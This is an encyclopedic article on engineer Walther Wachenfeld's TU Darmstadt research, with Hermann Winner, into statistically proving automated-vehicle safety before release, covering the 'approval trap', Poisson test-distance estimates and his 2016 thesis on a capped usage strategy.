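# Walther Wachenfeld: vehicle-safety research at TU Darmstadt under Hermann Winner

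## Engineering training and the Darmstadt institute

Walther Wachenfeld is a German engineer whose research concerns how a manufacturer can show, before automated vehicles go on sale, that they are safe enough to release. This is hard to show because serious accidents are rare. Wachenfeld (2017) calculates in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* that traffic in Germany in 2013 covered on average about 232 million kilometres between fatal accidents. A new car would have to drive several times that distance without a fatal accident to provide meaningful evidence of its safety. Wachenfeld earned his doctorate on the problem in December 2016 at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) under Hermann Winner, who then headed the university's Institute of Automotive Engineering (Fachgebiet Fahrzeugtechnik, or FZD).

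The title page of the thesis lists him as Dipl.-Ing. Walther Hans Karl Wachenfeld, from Schwalmstadt. The Dipl.-Ing. (Diplom-Ingenieur) is the traditional German engineering degree, roughly at master's level. The subject, university and year of his degree are not on the public record, nor are his starting date and first post at FZD. He was at the institute by November 2013, when the programme of a Munich conference listed him with Winner. Two years later, Wachenfeld and Winner both gave FZD as their address in *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, a book chapter on the release of autonomous vehicles.

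### FZD under Winner

Bert Breuer founded FZD in the university's mechanical engineering department in 1977 and worked mainly on braking and steering. Winner took over in 2002 and turned the institute towards the safety of driver assistance systems, according to TU Darmstadt's *History & Annual Reports*. He retired in 2021, and Steven Peters has led FZD since 2022.

Winner studied physics at Münster from 1976 to 1981 and received his doctorate there in 1987, on the movement of domain walls in ferromagnetic metals. That year he joined the supplier Robert Bosch, where he worked in advance development on drive-by-wire, an electrohydraulic brake and adaptive cruise control (ACC), which brakes and accelerates a car to hold its distance from the vehicle ahead. According to TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. Hermann Winner*, he headed series development of ACC from 1995 to 2001. For most of the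 1990s he sat on the international standards group for vehicle warning and control systems, and for five years he led its German counterpart.

This background is relevant to the release question. ACC applies the brakes on its own, and somebody at the manufacturer has to approve it before it can be sold. Winner had spent seven years working among the people who prepare that decision.

At Darmstadt, testing itself became a subject of research. In *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung*, a report for the German Federal Highway Research Institute, Weitzel, Winner and colleagues (2014) discussed how to validate assistance systems that sense their surroundings. All six authors were at FZD. Wachenfeld later drew on the group's work to describe how engineers choose test cases from the specification sheet, a risk analysis, or the range of values that can pass across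 a system's interfaces. He observed that all three methods treat the driver and vehicle together as the test object.

### Levels of automation, release and approval

Standard J3016, published by SAE (the Society of Automotive Engineers), contains the usual scale, from 0 to 5, for how much of the driving a system does instead of the human.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback when something goes wrong |
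|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human and system | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request |
| 4 | System | System | System, under some driving conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System, under all driving conditions |

ACC alone is level 1. ACC combined with a lane-keeping system that steers is level 2, and the driver must still watch the road and step in when needed. At level 3 the system takes over watching the road, and this is the change that matters for Wachenfeld. He uses "AD3+" for level 3 and above, and "automated vehicle" has the same meaning here. In 2016 he wrote that no such vehicle was yet in use on public streets.

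A finished prototype needs production release and type approval before it can reach customers. Production release, in German *Freigabe*, is the decision that a vehicle or function meets its requirements and may go into series production. Type approval is an official permit that the manufacturer has to apply for. For automated driving functions, German law also requires manufacturers to make a binding declaration in the system description that the vehicle meets the statutory requirements, according to a 2021 Bundestag paper.

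Type approval and production release can rely on different kinds of evidence. For electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid, the European type-approval rules allow a manufacturer to test one vehicle physically and use computer simulation to show that other variants of it comply. Wachenfeld knew of no other case in which simulation could replace a physical test. Before a production release, engineers use simulation heavily in the early stages, then move to test benches, proving grounds and public roads as real components become available. Wachenfeld noted that no safety-relevant function had reached a series-production car without tests in real vehicles.

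### The driver as backup

These tests are already expensive. Wachenfeld cites 36 million test kilometres for one generation of the Mercedes-Benz E-Class, and up to 2 million to validate a single assistance system. The distances are so long partly because an emergency brake, for example, rarely intervenes. Test drivers covered 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres between interventions of one brake's first, milder stage, and the stage meant for more critical situations never triggered.

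Even 36 million kilometres cover only a small part of what a car will meet in its owners' hands, because road surfaces, light, weather and other people's behaviour combine in so many ways. Manufacturers can nevertheless release the car because its drivers must be licensed. German law grants a licence only to someone who has reached a minimum age, is physically and mentally fit to drive, has had training and has passed a theoretical and a practical test. Engineers therefore have test drivers work through a sample of situations. If the test drivers can control the car in those, the engineers assume that any licensed driver will cope with the untested ones. The engineers have to establish controllability, meaning that the driver can correct or override whatever the system does. They assume that the driver is reliable and do not test this.

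In the 2011 volume *Zukunft der Fahrzeugführung kooperativ oder autonom?*, edited by Bruder and Winner, Winner and his FZD colleague Alexander Weitzel concluded from this that nobody has to determine whether the system drives better than a human as long as the driver can overrule it at any moment. The manufacturer only needs to argue that a driver performs no worse with the system's help than without it.

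Level 2 strains the arrangement because it relieves the driver of the work but still requires the driver to stay fully alert. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described that conflict in 1983, in an essay on the ironies of automation. Emergency systems strain the arrangement differently, because a brake that fires in the last second before a collision leaves the driver no time to override it. Winner and Weitzel answered that such a system has a narrow job. It only has to detect that a crash is about a second away, which happens roughly once in a million kilometres, and it acts where the driver has already failed to. The engineers still have to show that it almost never brakes without cause, or that the driver can cope when it does.

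The argument fails from level 3 upwards. The human at level 3 is still there to take over on request, but someone who is reading cannot correct a mistake that the system has not noticed. The sample of test situations then no longer supports any conclusion about the untested ones. Wachenfeld argues that the difficulty for a machine lies in the legal requirements on minimum age, fitness and eyesight, not in the theoretical and practical driving tests. These requirements stand in for much that the law never spells out: tens of thousands of kilometres of experience as a road user, a life among other people, and trained perception and movement. He knew of no valid method for testing a technical system for these.

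Test drives of automated cars are also less representative of later use. A professional test driver who is ready to intervene behaves differently from the future owner, who will not be watching. If the car is designed to travel empty, having a person at the wheel may change how other road users react to it.

### The approval trap before Wachenfeld

In the "approval trap", a manufacturer has developed an automated vehicle but cannot release it, because proving its safety by road testing would take too many kilometres. In a footnote to his thesis, Wachenfeld traces the basic idea to three papers with Winner as first author: "Quo vadis, FAS?" with G. Wolf in 2009 (FAS is the German abbreviation for driver assistance systems), "Die Freigabefalle des autonomen Fahrens" with Weitzel in 2011, and "Absicherung automatischen Fahrens" with Wachenfeld in 2013.

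Winner and Weitzel presented the 2011 paper, based on the 2009 text, at a Darmstadt colloquium on whether the future of driving would be cooperative or autonomous. Supporters of cooperative driving wanted the driver to remain the decision-maker and backup however much the car did, while supporters of autonomous driving wanted to do without the driver and therefore faced the release problem.

The paper opens with several concessions to optimists about self-driving cars. Robot cars had completed the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American competition in a mock city, in 2007. By 2010 Google's self-driving project had recorded more than 200,000 kilometres, and individual carmakers were promising production-ready vehicles by 2020. Winner and Weitzel found that technically plausible. They also assumed, for the sake of argument, that legislators would amend the Vienna Convention on road traffic and cap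 manufacturers' liability, as treaties do for airlines.

They did not set aside the legal principle that the new vehicle must not raise the expected risk for anyone it affects. That includes its own passengers, people in oncoming and overtaking cars, cyclists, pedestrians and, on country roads, a herdsman with his cows. The manufacturer must show this for each group, using recognised methods, before the vehicle is allowed on the road.

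Without a driver as a safeguard, endurance testing is the natural way to try to prove that a car is safe. Winner and Weitzel took the easiest case, a car that drives itself only on the Autobahn. Using the Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare, independent events), they estimated that the proof would require about 100 million test kilometres and several hundred million euros. They thought a manufacturer might conceivably pay that once. But every change to the system would require repeating the whole test, and the required level of safety would keep rising because ordinary cars were getting safer too.

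They then looked for a way to shorten the testing but found none. Engineers who test the durability of a component leave out the harmless part of its working life and raise the load for the rest, so that years of wear fit into weeks. This works for parts that wear out, but an automated car has accidents because it makes wrong decisions, and nobody knew how to speed those up. They thought simulation was indispensable for development but could not come close to reproducing the variety in several million kilometres of real traffic.

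Their solution was to measure driving ability. They argued that in many traffic situations nobody can say for certain which reaction is right, even afterwards, because a car may crash after the best available decision or avoid a crash after a bad one. They therefore proposed that the machine should have to drive "more correctly" than a comparison group, such as healthy and experienced frequent drivers. One model was the Elo rating in chess, which expresses a player's expected results as one number. They acknowledged that the comparison had limits. A chess computer receives the position complete and correct, whereas a car first has to perceive its surroundings, and human and computer chess players earned their ratings in separate pools.

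They wanted a measure that was valid for the intended area of use, allowed humans and machines to be compared, sorted vehicles into clear classes, cost far less than endurance testing and could not be passed by training for the test. They considered validity unattainable, strictly speaking, because the abilities a vehicle needs are fully clear only once it is in use. They thought the best substitute was to introduce automation in steps so small that experience with one system would carry over to the next at an acceptable risk. They compared the research effort to the genome project, and in 2011 they predicted that no autonomous vehicle would be admitted to public roads until a generally accepted measure existed.

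The paper uses the terms release and approval rather loosely. Its title has *Freigabe* (release), the section that states the problem has *Zulassung* (admission to traffic), and the term for the difficulty in the text is "Testdilemma". This does little harm to the argument, because the missing proof blocks both decisions. Without that proof, a manufacturer has no sound basis for releasing the car, and an authority that applies the risk principle has no sound basis for admitting it.

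### The 2013 paper

Wachenfeld's first paper on the subject with Winner, "Absicherung automatischen Fahrens" ("Validating automated driving"), opened the closing plenary session of a driver assistance conference in Munich on 29 November 2013. The conference's motto was "The road to automated driving". The programme, TU München's *6. Tagung Fahrerassistenz* (2013), lists Winner first. In his thesis, Wachenfeld cites the paper as the source for his section on the millions of kilometres a fully automated vehicle would have to drive on public roads before its production release.

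By the time Wachenfeld joined the work, Winner and his earlier co-authors had published its main elements: the loss of the driver as backup, the name of the trap, and a Poisson estimate of the test distance. For a fuller account of the idea, Wachenfeld refers readers to a text that Winner published alone in 2015. The measure of driving ability that Winner and Weitzel had hoped for was still missing when Wachenfeld wrote his thesis, and he looked for another solution in accident statistics and a cautious introduction of the vehicles.

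The term spread beyond Darmstadt. Udo Steininger, who had contributed on behalf of the testing company TÜV SÜD to another talk at the Munich conference, was still using it eight years later, when he opened his chapter on validation in *Automatisiertes Fahren* with a section headed "Die Freigabefalle" (Steininger, 2021).

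## The Villa Ladenburg project and the release chapter

### The project and its book

Wachenfeld wrote four chapters, all with Winner, for a book on autonomous driving that came out of "Villa Ladenburg", a research project of the Daimler and Benz Foundation. The foundation, a non-profit in the town of Ladenburg, put about 1.5 million euros into the project. In August 2013 it invited journalists to a briefing in Berlin. The invitation, the Daimler und Benz Stiftung's *Autonomes Fahren* (2013), lists some of the questions for the researchers: whether people would accept the vehicles, who is responsible after an accident, and how driver and vehicle can communicate intuitively. The project's exact start date is not public, but when the foundation presented the book on 5 May 2015, it had been supporting the researchers for more than two years, according to its press release, *Gesellschaft, Mobilität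 und Zukunft* (2015).

Four professors formed the core team. Its spokesman was Markus Maurer of TU Braunschweig, an electrical engineer who had worked on driver assistance at Audi. The others were Winner; Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University; and Barbara Lenz, a geographer who headed transport research at the German Aerospace Center. They brought in about twenty more people from fields such as law, ethics and traffic planning.

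The foundation described their analyses as independent of interest groups, although it had close ties to the carmaker Daimler. Thomas Weber, who ran research and Mercedes-Benz development on Daimler's management board, also chaired the foundation's board of trustees. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Requirements to Develop Safe Automated Vehicles*, Winkle (2020) thanks an advisory board of five Daimler employees and two outsiders, one of them the president of the German car industry's association.

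The core team edited the 756-page book, *Autonomes Fahren* (2015). The English edition, *Autonomous Driving*, followed in May 2016. Both are free to read. Wachenfeld co-wrote four chapters. He is first author of three, and Winner is first author of the fourth, on vehicle design.

A short profile of Wachenfeld accompanies *Who is driving then?* (2015), Jutta Witte's interview with him and Winner for TU Darmstadt's research magazine. It describes him as a research assistant at FZD and a member of the project team until the end of October 2015. According to the profile, he studied electrical engineering and information technology at TU Darmstadt, specialising in mechatronics.

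### Four use cases

"Autonomous driving" can mean a car that parks itself or a taxi without a steering wheel. A lawyer and an engineer who have different vehicles in mind will misunderstand each other. The book's second chapter, *Use-Cases des autonomen Fahrens* (2015), therefore defined four reference vehicles for all the contributors. Wachenfeld and Winner wrote it with Gerdes, Lenz, Maurer, Sven Beiker (formerly of Stanford), Eva Fraedrich of Humboldt University in Berlin, and Thomas Winkle of TU München.

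| Use case | Top speed | Where it drives itself | Who helps if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway pilot | 120 km/h | Motorways | Driver on board |
| Valet parking | 30 km/h | Car parks and nearby streets | Nobody |
| Full automation with a driver available | 240 km/h | Almost all roads, once someone has cleared them for it | Driver on board |
| Vehicle on demand | 120 km/h | Almost all roads | Remote operator |

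In all four, nobody has to watch the road while the system is driving, and the system can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, which corresponds roughly to SAE level 4. The authors saw the motorway pilot and valet parking as starting points and the other two as later developments.

Wachenfeld and colleagues described each vehicle by nine characteristics, including its weight, the other road users it may meet, and who may intervene in its driving. In the motorway pilot, only the user can intervene. A passenger in a vehicle on demand can request a "safe exit", a stop at the next safe place, but the operating company or the police can overrule the request, and the passenger then has to stay in the car. They also assumed that each system drives about as well as a human, but left open how to measure or prove this.

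### Effects on the vehicle

In chapter 13, Winner and Wachenfeld used the four cases to ask whether automation would change car design, and they expected no revolution. In three of the cases a human still drives part of the way, so the car needs a driver's seat, controls and a clear view out. Only the vehicle on demand can do without them. Its passengers could face any direction or lie down, but they would still need seat belts and airbags as long as human drivers share the road.

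Comfort has physical limits too. To cancel the sideways force on someone reading or sleeping, a car would have to lean 6 to 12 degrees into ordinary bends. In one set of experiments, people noticed a rolling motion once its acceleration exceeded about 4 degrees per second squared. Below that limit, the car needs about 2.5 seconds to reach even 6 degrees, so it has to plan its movements well ahead. The authors expected the largest changes inside the car, where people would have time for other things. In the interview, Wachenfeld suggested a mobile office or a dining room on wheels.

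### Why engineers can no longer leave test cases out

"The Release of Autonomous Vehicles", chapter 21, deals with the proof of safety that is assumed in the use cases. For today's cars, engineers test a sample of situations and rely on a licensed driver to cope with the rest. Wachenfeld and Winner call this combination of test drives for the car and a driving test for the driver a metric, because engineers can use it to judge the car's safety from a limited number of cases.

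Without a driver, the second half of the metric is missing, and the engineers can no longer justify leaving situations out of the tests. Testing becomes easier in one respect, because it no longer has to allow for differences between drivers, but the system has to take over everything the driver did. Wachenfeld and Winner describe this using a model by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished automatic reactions, the use of learned rules, and reasoning in situations for which a person has no rule. The existing tests hardly measure these abilities.

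They also looked for a method to borrow from aircraft and trains. Airliners still carry pilots who supervise the automation. Nuremberg has a driverless underground line, but it runs in a closed space, with outside monitoring and technical systems that keep trains apart. Road traffic has no such protection, so they thought only partial solutions, such as those for reliable components, could be applied to it.

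### The test distance

If no sample is good enough, accident statistics are the only measure Wachenfeld and Winner knew of that would show whether an automated vehicle raises or lowers the risk. They used fatal accidents because these are the hardest case to prove. German police recorded 3,375 of them in 2012 over 709 billion kilometres of driving, an average of one per 210 million kilometres.

The average alone does not settle the length of a test, because accidents happen at random. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k accidents when λ are expected:

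P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the test distance divided by the vehicle's safety performance, which is its expected distance between two fatal accidents. Suppose an ordinary car and an automated car twice as safe each drive 420 million kilometres, so that the distance factor is 2. The expected number of fatal accidents is two for the ordinary car and one for the automated car. The automated car has a 37% probability of exactly one fatal accident, and the ordinary car has a 14% probability of none. Both happen in about one comparison in twenty, and the safer car then looks worse.

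The test therefore has to be longer. Wachenfeld and Winner allowed an error of 5%, so a vehicle less safe than the benchmark may pass at most one time in twenty. If no fatal accident is allowed during the test, e^(−λ) has to fall to 0.05, which happens at λ = 3. The distance factor is then 3, and the test covers 630 million kilometres.

A vehicle exactly as safe as today's traffic would also pass only 5% of the time, and no manufacturer would pay for a test with those odds. For an even chance, the vehicle's own expected number of accidents over the same distance has to fall to 0.69, because e^(−0.69) is one half. Three divided by 0.69 is about 4.3, so the vehicle must be 4.3 times as safe as the benchmark. A less outstanding vehicle needs a longer test in which some accidents are allowed. The formula gives these values:

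| Fatal accidents allowed | Distance factor | Safety needed for an even chance of passing | Test distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.3 times the benchmark | 0.6 billion km |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.8 times | 1.0 billion km |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.1 times | 1.6 billion km |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.9 times | 2.2 billion km |

Wachenfeld and Winner round the last row to a factor of 10 and a vehicle twice as safe, which gives 2.1 billion kilometres. That is almost sixty times the 36 million kilometres that Mercedes-Benz drove for the E-Class. A car that really is twice as safe would still fail the test about half the time, and it could pass with as many as five fatal accidents.

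The required test distance is longer when the benchmark is safer, because rarer accidents take more driving to observe. German motorways averaged one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, so the same test for a motorway pilot takes 6.62 billion kilometres. By 2013, the average distance between fatal accidents on all German roads had risen to 232 million kilometres, which adds about a tenth to every distance in the table.

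### How much depends on the assumptions

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND Corporation published a similar estimate in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death would show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is again three times the average distance between two deaths. The German figure is higher only because the benchmark is different.

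Kalra and Paddock's longer test would give a vehicle 20% better than human drivers an 80% chance of passing. It would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The two teams largely share the same assumptions, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic, which is standard, but is no evidence for the assumptions.

Wachenfeld and Winner called their calculation theoretical and its assumptions "freely made", and wrote that the requirement to be no worse than today is in no way imperative. In their view, approval depends on the ratio of the new risks that automation creates to the old risks that it removes. A ratio below 1 means that traffic becomes safer. But society tolerates motorcycles, which are far more dangerous than cars, because riders enjoy them and carry most of the risk themselves. Attitudes to nuclear power differ between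 countries and change over time. They therefore named no acceptable ratio and left that decision to the people whom the vehicles would affect.

This choice greatly affects the result. If a society accepted automated vehicles with one fatal accident per 105 million kilometres, half as safe as traffic in 2012, a vehicle twice as safe as that traffic would be four times as safe as the limit. It would have almost an even chance of passing a test of 315 million kilometres without a fatal accident, whereas the stricter rule requires 2.1 billion. Few governments would openly accept such a limit, but the example shows that the required distance depends on policy as well as statistics.

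Counting less serious accidents would shorten the test much more. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But automation may change the mix of accidents. Wachenfeld and Winner thought serious accidents might fall while minor ones rose, and the reverse is just as conceivable. A good record on injuries is therefore weak evidence about deaths until someone shows how the two are related in automated vehicles.

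Other omissions make the estimate too low. The formula describes one unchanged vehicle, so testing would have to start again if the system were modified. Testing with and without passengers could double the distance. Winner and Weitzel's 2011 estimate for the Autobahn was about 100 million kilometres, so different inputs can change the result by a factor of more than sixty. The exact number is therefore unreliable. The conclusion that road testing alone cannot prove a low rate of fatal accidents before a vehicle goes on sale is much better supported, because even the shortest test, in which nobody dies, takes hundreds of millions of kilometres.

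### Smaller steps and faster tests

Wachenfeld and Winner proposed extending functions that manufacturers have already released. A release remains valid as long as the use stays the same, so engineers only have to prove the safety of what is new, such as a higher speed, another type of road or less human supervision. A developer would start in a motorway traffic jam, where speeds are low and there are few kinds of road user, but a statistician would start where humans drive worst, because a lower benchmark takes less testing to meet.

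In the interview, Wachenfeld suspected that the difficulty of proving safety had also changed Google's plans. After early trials on highways, the company was testing cars at no more than 25 miles per hour, slow enough to stop with twenty metres of visibility. German carmakers were already adding automation gradually to conventional cars. Each small step needs less proof, but still needs some. A motorway pilot drives at high speed without a supervising driver, and the calculation gives the highest number of required kilometres for this step.

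The other approach is to test faster, partly by choosing better test cases. Engineers can collect only the critical situations from large fleets, an idea close to later scenario-based testing. They can also use an algorithm to search a simulation for the conditions in which the vehicle performs worst. Or they can prove mathematically that a safety concept prevents collisions, which might make it unnecessary to test the whole vehicle in every situation. Selecting critical situations requires a valid measure of how dangerous they are, which Wachenfeld and Winner considered an unsolved problem.

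Engineers can also replace part of the real world in their tests. They can stage and repeat a dangerous encounter on a proving ground. They can run simulations day and night on many computers at once, before a prototype exists. But every model simplifies, and a simplification that hides a fault makes the result worthless. A mathematical proof has the same weakness, because it holds only if the real vehicle behaves like the modeled one. Real driving therefore remains necessary, if only to check the models. Wachenfeld's thesis later added a usage strategy, which limits how far the vehicles may drive while their safety is uncertain.

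Wachenfeld and Winner expected the first accident caused by an autonomous vehicle to call its release into question. They wanted a public debate on the grounds for release rather than a decision by the car industry alone.

### Vehicles that go on learning

In chapter 22, "Do Autonomous Vehicles Learn?", Wachenfeld and Winner addressed the problem of testing vehicles that learn on the road. Such vehicles keep changing, and any change casts doubt on the tests they have passed. Human drivers improve with experience, and a machine that replaces them might have to adapt as well. Machine learning, in which a program uses data to improve at a task, offers a way to do this.

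How engineers can test a learning system depends on when it learns. If they train it during development and then freeze it, they can test the finished version much like any other component. Testing is still hard because it is difficult to tell from a neural network's internal values how it reaches its outputs. Engineers can break the problem into smaller models that experts can check, or confine the system's inputs and outputs to the range of its training data, but both measures give up some of the benefit of learning. If the system keeps learning after the sale, the version on the road will differ from the one the manufacturer released.

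One solution is to restrict learning to a few parameters within fixed limits, as automatic gearboxes do when they adapt to a driver, so that engineers can test the whole range in advance. A car that learns more freely has to check itself. It can test each change before using it, though a production car may lack the computing power, or it can adopt the change, monitor its own behaviour and switch to a conventional backup system when something goes wrong.

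Both kinds of self-check need a measure of safe driving that works before an accident happens. A common one is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second is three seconds from collision. The measure assumes that both cars keep their speed. This kind of calculation shows no danger when two cars are about to pass each other in opposite lanes, although one driver may drift across the line. More complex methods assign probabilities to the possible movements, but Wachenfeld and Winner found none that gave a validated estimate of both the likelihood and severity of an accident.

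They also considered letting cars learn in traffic as people do. Society lets drivers learn without checking every new habit, and relies on police controls and the reactions of others to correct them. A car learning this way would use untested changes in traffic, which raises the risk. Cars of one series also share their software, so an error can affect the whole fleet, although a useful lesson can spread just as fast. It is safer to collect data from the cars, have the manufacturer test an improved version, and install it later as an update. They expected that cars learning on the road would at first need a conventional system running alongside to keep the learned behaviour within safe limits.

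## The doctoral thesis of 2016: introducing vehicles whose safety is uncertain

Wachenfeld submitted *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* on 19 October 2016 and took the oral examination on 20 December. TU Darmstadt published the thesis in February 2017. Winner was the first referee. The second was Armin Grunwald, a scholar of technology assessment who had written about the social risks of autonomous driving for the Villa Ladenburg book.

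The thesis builds on the release chapter's conclusion that road testing could not prove in advance that the first automated vehicles were as safe as human drivers. Wachenfeld therefore asked how to introduce them while their safety was still uncertain.

### Accidents as a random process

The argument assumes that a single number, the safety performance, is enough to describe how safe a vehicle is. To justify this, Wachenfeld divides the driven distance into pieces so short, a metre for example, that each can contain at most one accident. Each piece is then like the toss of a very lopsided coin. Because there are a huge number of pieces and an accident is very unlikely in each, the total number of accidents follows the Poisson distribution. The same distribution fits the deaths from horse kicks in ten Prussian army corps over twenty years, which Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz analysed in 1898.

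Two of the model's conditions hold only roughly on the road. The model requires the risk to be the same everywhere, but roads have accident black spots, so the test routes have to represent later use. It also requires accidents to be independent, which they are not if the vehicles learn from earlier ones. Wachenfeld assumed a vehicle that does not change. He kept the Poisson distribution because the alternatives need more parameters, and nobody can know their values before the vehicles have driven in traffic. That is reasonable for a first model, but if conditions shift from year to year, real accident counts will vary more than it predicts.

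### Neither safer nor less safe

If nobody can prove that a vehicle is safe, can somebody prove that it is unsafe? Wachenfeld used the same statistics for both. Suppose a vehicle has k accidents in a test, and e is the error that one is willing to accept. For a vehicle exactly as safe as the benchmark, one calculates two probabilities:

- The test proves the vehicle safer if P(k accidents or fewer) ≤ e.
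- The test proves it less safe if P(k accidents or more) ≤ e.

The thesis uses German motorways in 2013 as its benchmark, with 379 fatal accidents in 224 billion kilometres, or one per 592 million. If an automated car has two fatal accidents and the accepted error is 5%, the test proves the car less safe than the benchmark only if both accidents happen within 210 million kilometres, and safer only if the car has covered at least 3.7 billion. The test is inconclusive for distances between these two limits.

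A manufacturer who tests for a few million kilometres will almost certainly end up in that gap, with no proof that the cars are dangerous or that they are safe. Supporters and opponents of the cars can then both correctly cite the lack of proof. The same arithmetic applies to human drivers. Wachenfeld cites two researchers who argued that nobody drives far enough in a lifetime to prove statistically that he or she is a bad driver.

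### Two requirements instead of one

Wachenfeld therefore gave up the single requirement "safer than today" and asked who bears the risk. He adopted Grunwald's distinction between risks that people choose and risks that others impose on them. The user of an automated car chooses to get in and gets most of the benefit. Other road users cannot avoid the car without giving up much of their own mobility, and more than 92% of people in Germany take part in traffic.

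Wachenfeld thinks users should see honest best-case and worst-case estimates of the car's safety so that they can decide for themselves. After 100 million test kilometres without a fatal accident, and with an accepted error of 1%, the manufacturer can only rule out rates above one fatal accident per 22 million kilometres, which is 27 times the benchmark rate. For comparison, Wachenfeld notes that motorcycling in Germany causes about 15 times as many deaths per kilometre as driving a car. The automated car may be far safer than its worst-case estimate, but the test cannot show this.

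Society gets a stricter guarantee, a cap on the number of accidents. Wachenfeld derived one possible cap from fluctuations in accident figures. Between 1992 and 2014, the yearly number of fatal accidents on German motorways typically differed from its long-term trend by 39. A smaller rise can't be distinguished from normal variation, so he proposed 39 as the limit of what society can detect. Because nobody can yet prove the vehicles' accident rate per kilometre, keeping to the cap means limiting how many kilometres they drive. He quotes the physician Paracelsus, who wrote that only the dose decides whether a thing is a poison.

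### The usage strategy

The two requirements lead to a procedure that continues long after the first sale:

1. The manufacturer chooses a benchmark for each severity of accident and tests the vehicle on representative roads, with a driver ready to intervene.
2. From the distance and the accidents, it calculates the best-case and worst-case safety performance.
3. It takes the tolerated number of accidents for the coming year and works out how far all the automated vehicles together may drive, assuming that the worst case is true.
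4. It releases only as many vehicles as this distance allows, or lets the software limit how much each one drives.
5. It counts the new kilometres and accidents, updates both estimates and resets the limit.

The loop runs until the worst case is better than the benchmark, which proves the vehicle safer, or the best case is worse, which proves it less safe. The counting continues afterwards because traffic changes and a proof covers only the past.

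After 29.6 million test kilometres without a fatal accident, the worst case at 5% error is one fatal accident per 9.9 million kilometres. For the fleet to stay within a cap of 39 fatal accidents with 95% probability, the expected number must be no more than about 30. The fleet's limit for the first year is therefore almost 300 million kilometres. That is enough for more than 70,000 cars, since an average German vehicle covers some 4,000 kilometres a year on motorways. Every kilometre without a fatal accident improves the estimate and raises the limit, while each fatal accident lowers it.

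Wachenfeld considered three lengths for the initial test. The longest, 100 million kilometres, is an estimate from the literature. The second, 29.6 million, comes from the rule that a single fatal accident should not be enough to prove the car less safe than the benchmark. The shortest, 2.67 million, comes from a calculation of costs. A test kilometre costs about €2.65, while a kilometre of normal use saves the driver time worth 52 cents. An accident costs on average €32,900 if it causes injuries and €1.26 million if it is fatal. Testing should stop once the worst-case expected accident costs fall below the cost of testing plus the benefit of use.

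The cost rule is very lenient. It permits sales even when the manufacturer can rule out only rates above one fatal accident per 0.9 million kilometres, which is over 600 times the benchmark rate. It also weighs the user's saved time against injuries that others may suffer, although Wachenfeld had separated the two groups because they do not share the risks and benefits equally. The cap on accidents has to make up for this.

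### The simulated motorway pilot

Wachenfeld tried out the strategy by simulating thirty years of a motorway pilot in Germany. He combined four assumptions about the vehicle's true safety with three choices for each part of the strategy, which gave 108 simulations.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| True safety, compared with the benchmark | 0.1, 0.2, 1.34 and 10 times |
| Test distance before release | 2.67, 29.6 and 100 million km |
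| Basic cap on fatal accidents per year | 0, 3 and 39 |
| Tolerated number | Basic cap alone, or with one of two additions |

The values 0.2 and 1.34 represent the range of human drivers in a British study, from inexperienced 17-year-olds to the most experienced. The other two values represent systems far outside that range.

One of the two additions treats automated driving as a replacement for human driving and raises the tolerated number of accidents by the number that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The other gives the vehicles a credit for serving people whose disabilities limit their mobility, to whom Wachenfeld attributed about 6% of the demand. The credit equals the number of accidents that inexperienced young drivers would have had while meeting this demand, and every accident the vehicles cause reduces it.

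With the basic cap of 39 and a test of 29.6 million kilometres, the four vehicles reached a verdict at very different times:

| True safety | Verdict | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times the benchmark | Less safe | 0.29 years |
| 0.2 times | Less safe | 0.46 years |
| 1.34 times | Safer | 3.35 years |
| 10 times | Safer | 0.62 years |

The strategy identifies a bad vehicle within months, because a few accidents are enough. At the 1% error used here, three fatal accidents within 258 million kilometres prove that a vehicle is less safe than the benchmark. Proving that a vehicle is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer. By the same formulas, the vehicle that is 1.34 times as safe has to cover almost 50 billion kilometres and will have about 60 fatal accidents before anyone can prove its advantage. Human drivers would have had about 80 over that distance.

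The cap has the strongest influence. With a cap of zero, fewer than 2,000 vehicles could be on the road after thirty years, in a country with more than 50 million. With a cap of three, the safety of the vehicle that is 1.34 times as safe was still undecided when the simulation ended. With a cap of 39, its use levelled off at about a tenth of all motorway driving. A society that tolerates almost no accidents therefore learns very little about the vehicles, including whether they would have saved lives.

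The length of the initial test hardly changed the date of the proof, which came in the fourth year in all three cases, because nearly all the kilometres came from normal use. But it did affect how soon the fleet would reach its limit. If every newly registered vehicle had the system, this would happen 15 hours after release with the shortest test and after about a week with the middle one.

That assumption about demand also makes the results come sooner than they would in practice. Electronic stability control took about twenty years to reach every new car in Germany. At that pace, the fleet would need about nine years to collect the almost 50 billion kilometres. The simulation also used the expected number of accidents instead of drawing them at random, and kept the safety of vehicles and traffic constant. It shows how the strategy works on average, but not how often chance would hold back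 a safe vehicle or let a dangerous one spread.

Later chapters of the thesis cover the data a real application would need. One proposal is VAAFO, which assesses automation in vehicles on the road without letting it control them.

### How much harm is acceptable?

Wachenfeld ended his summary by asking how much harm from a machine is acceptable to the people exposed to it, a question he called unavoidable. He left the answer to those people, as he had in the release chapter. His formulas only convert a tolerated number of accidents into a permitted distance.

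One objection is that pedestrians and other drivers bear the uncertainty without having agreed to it. Wachenfeld describes this problem himself, and assumes that in the early years the benefits go to people who can decline the risk, while people who cannot decline it get almost nothing.

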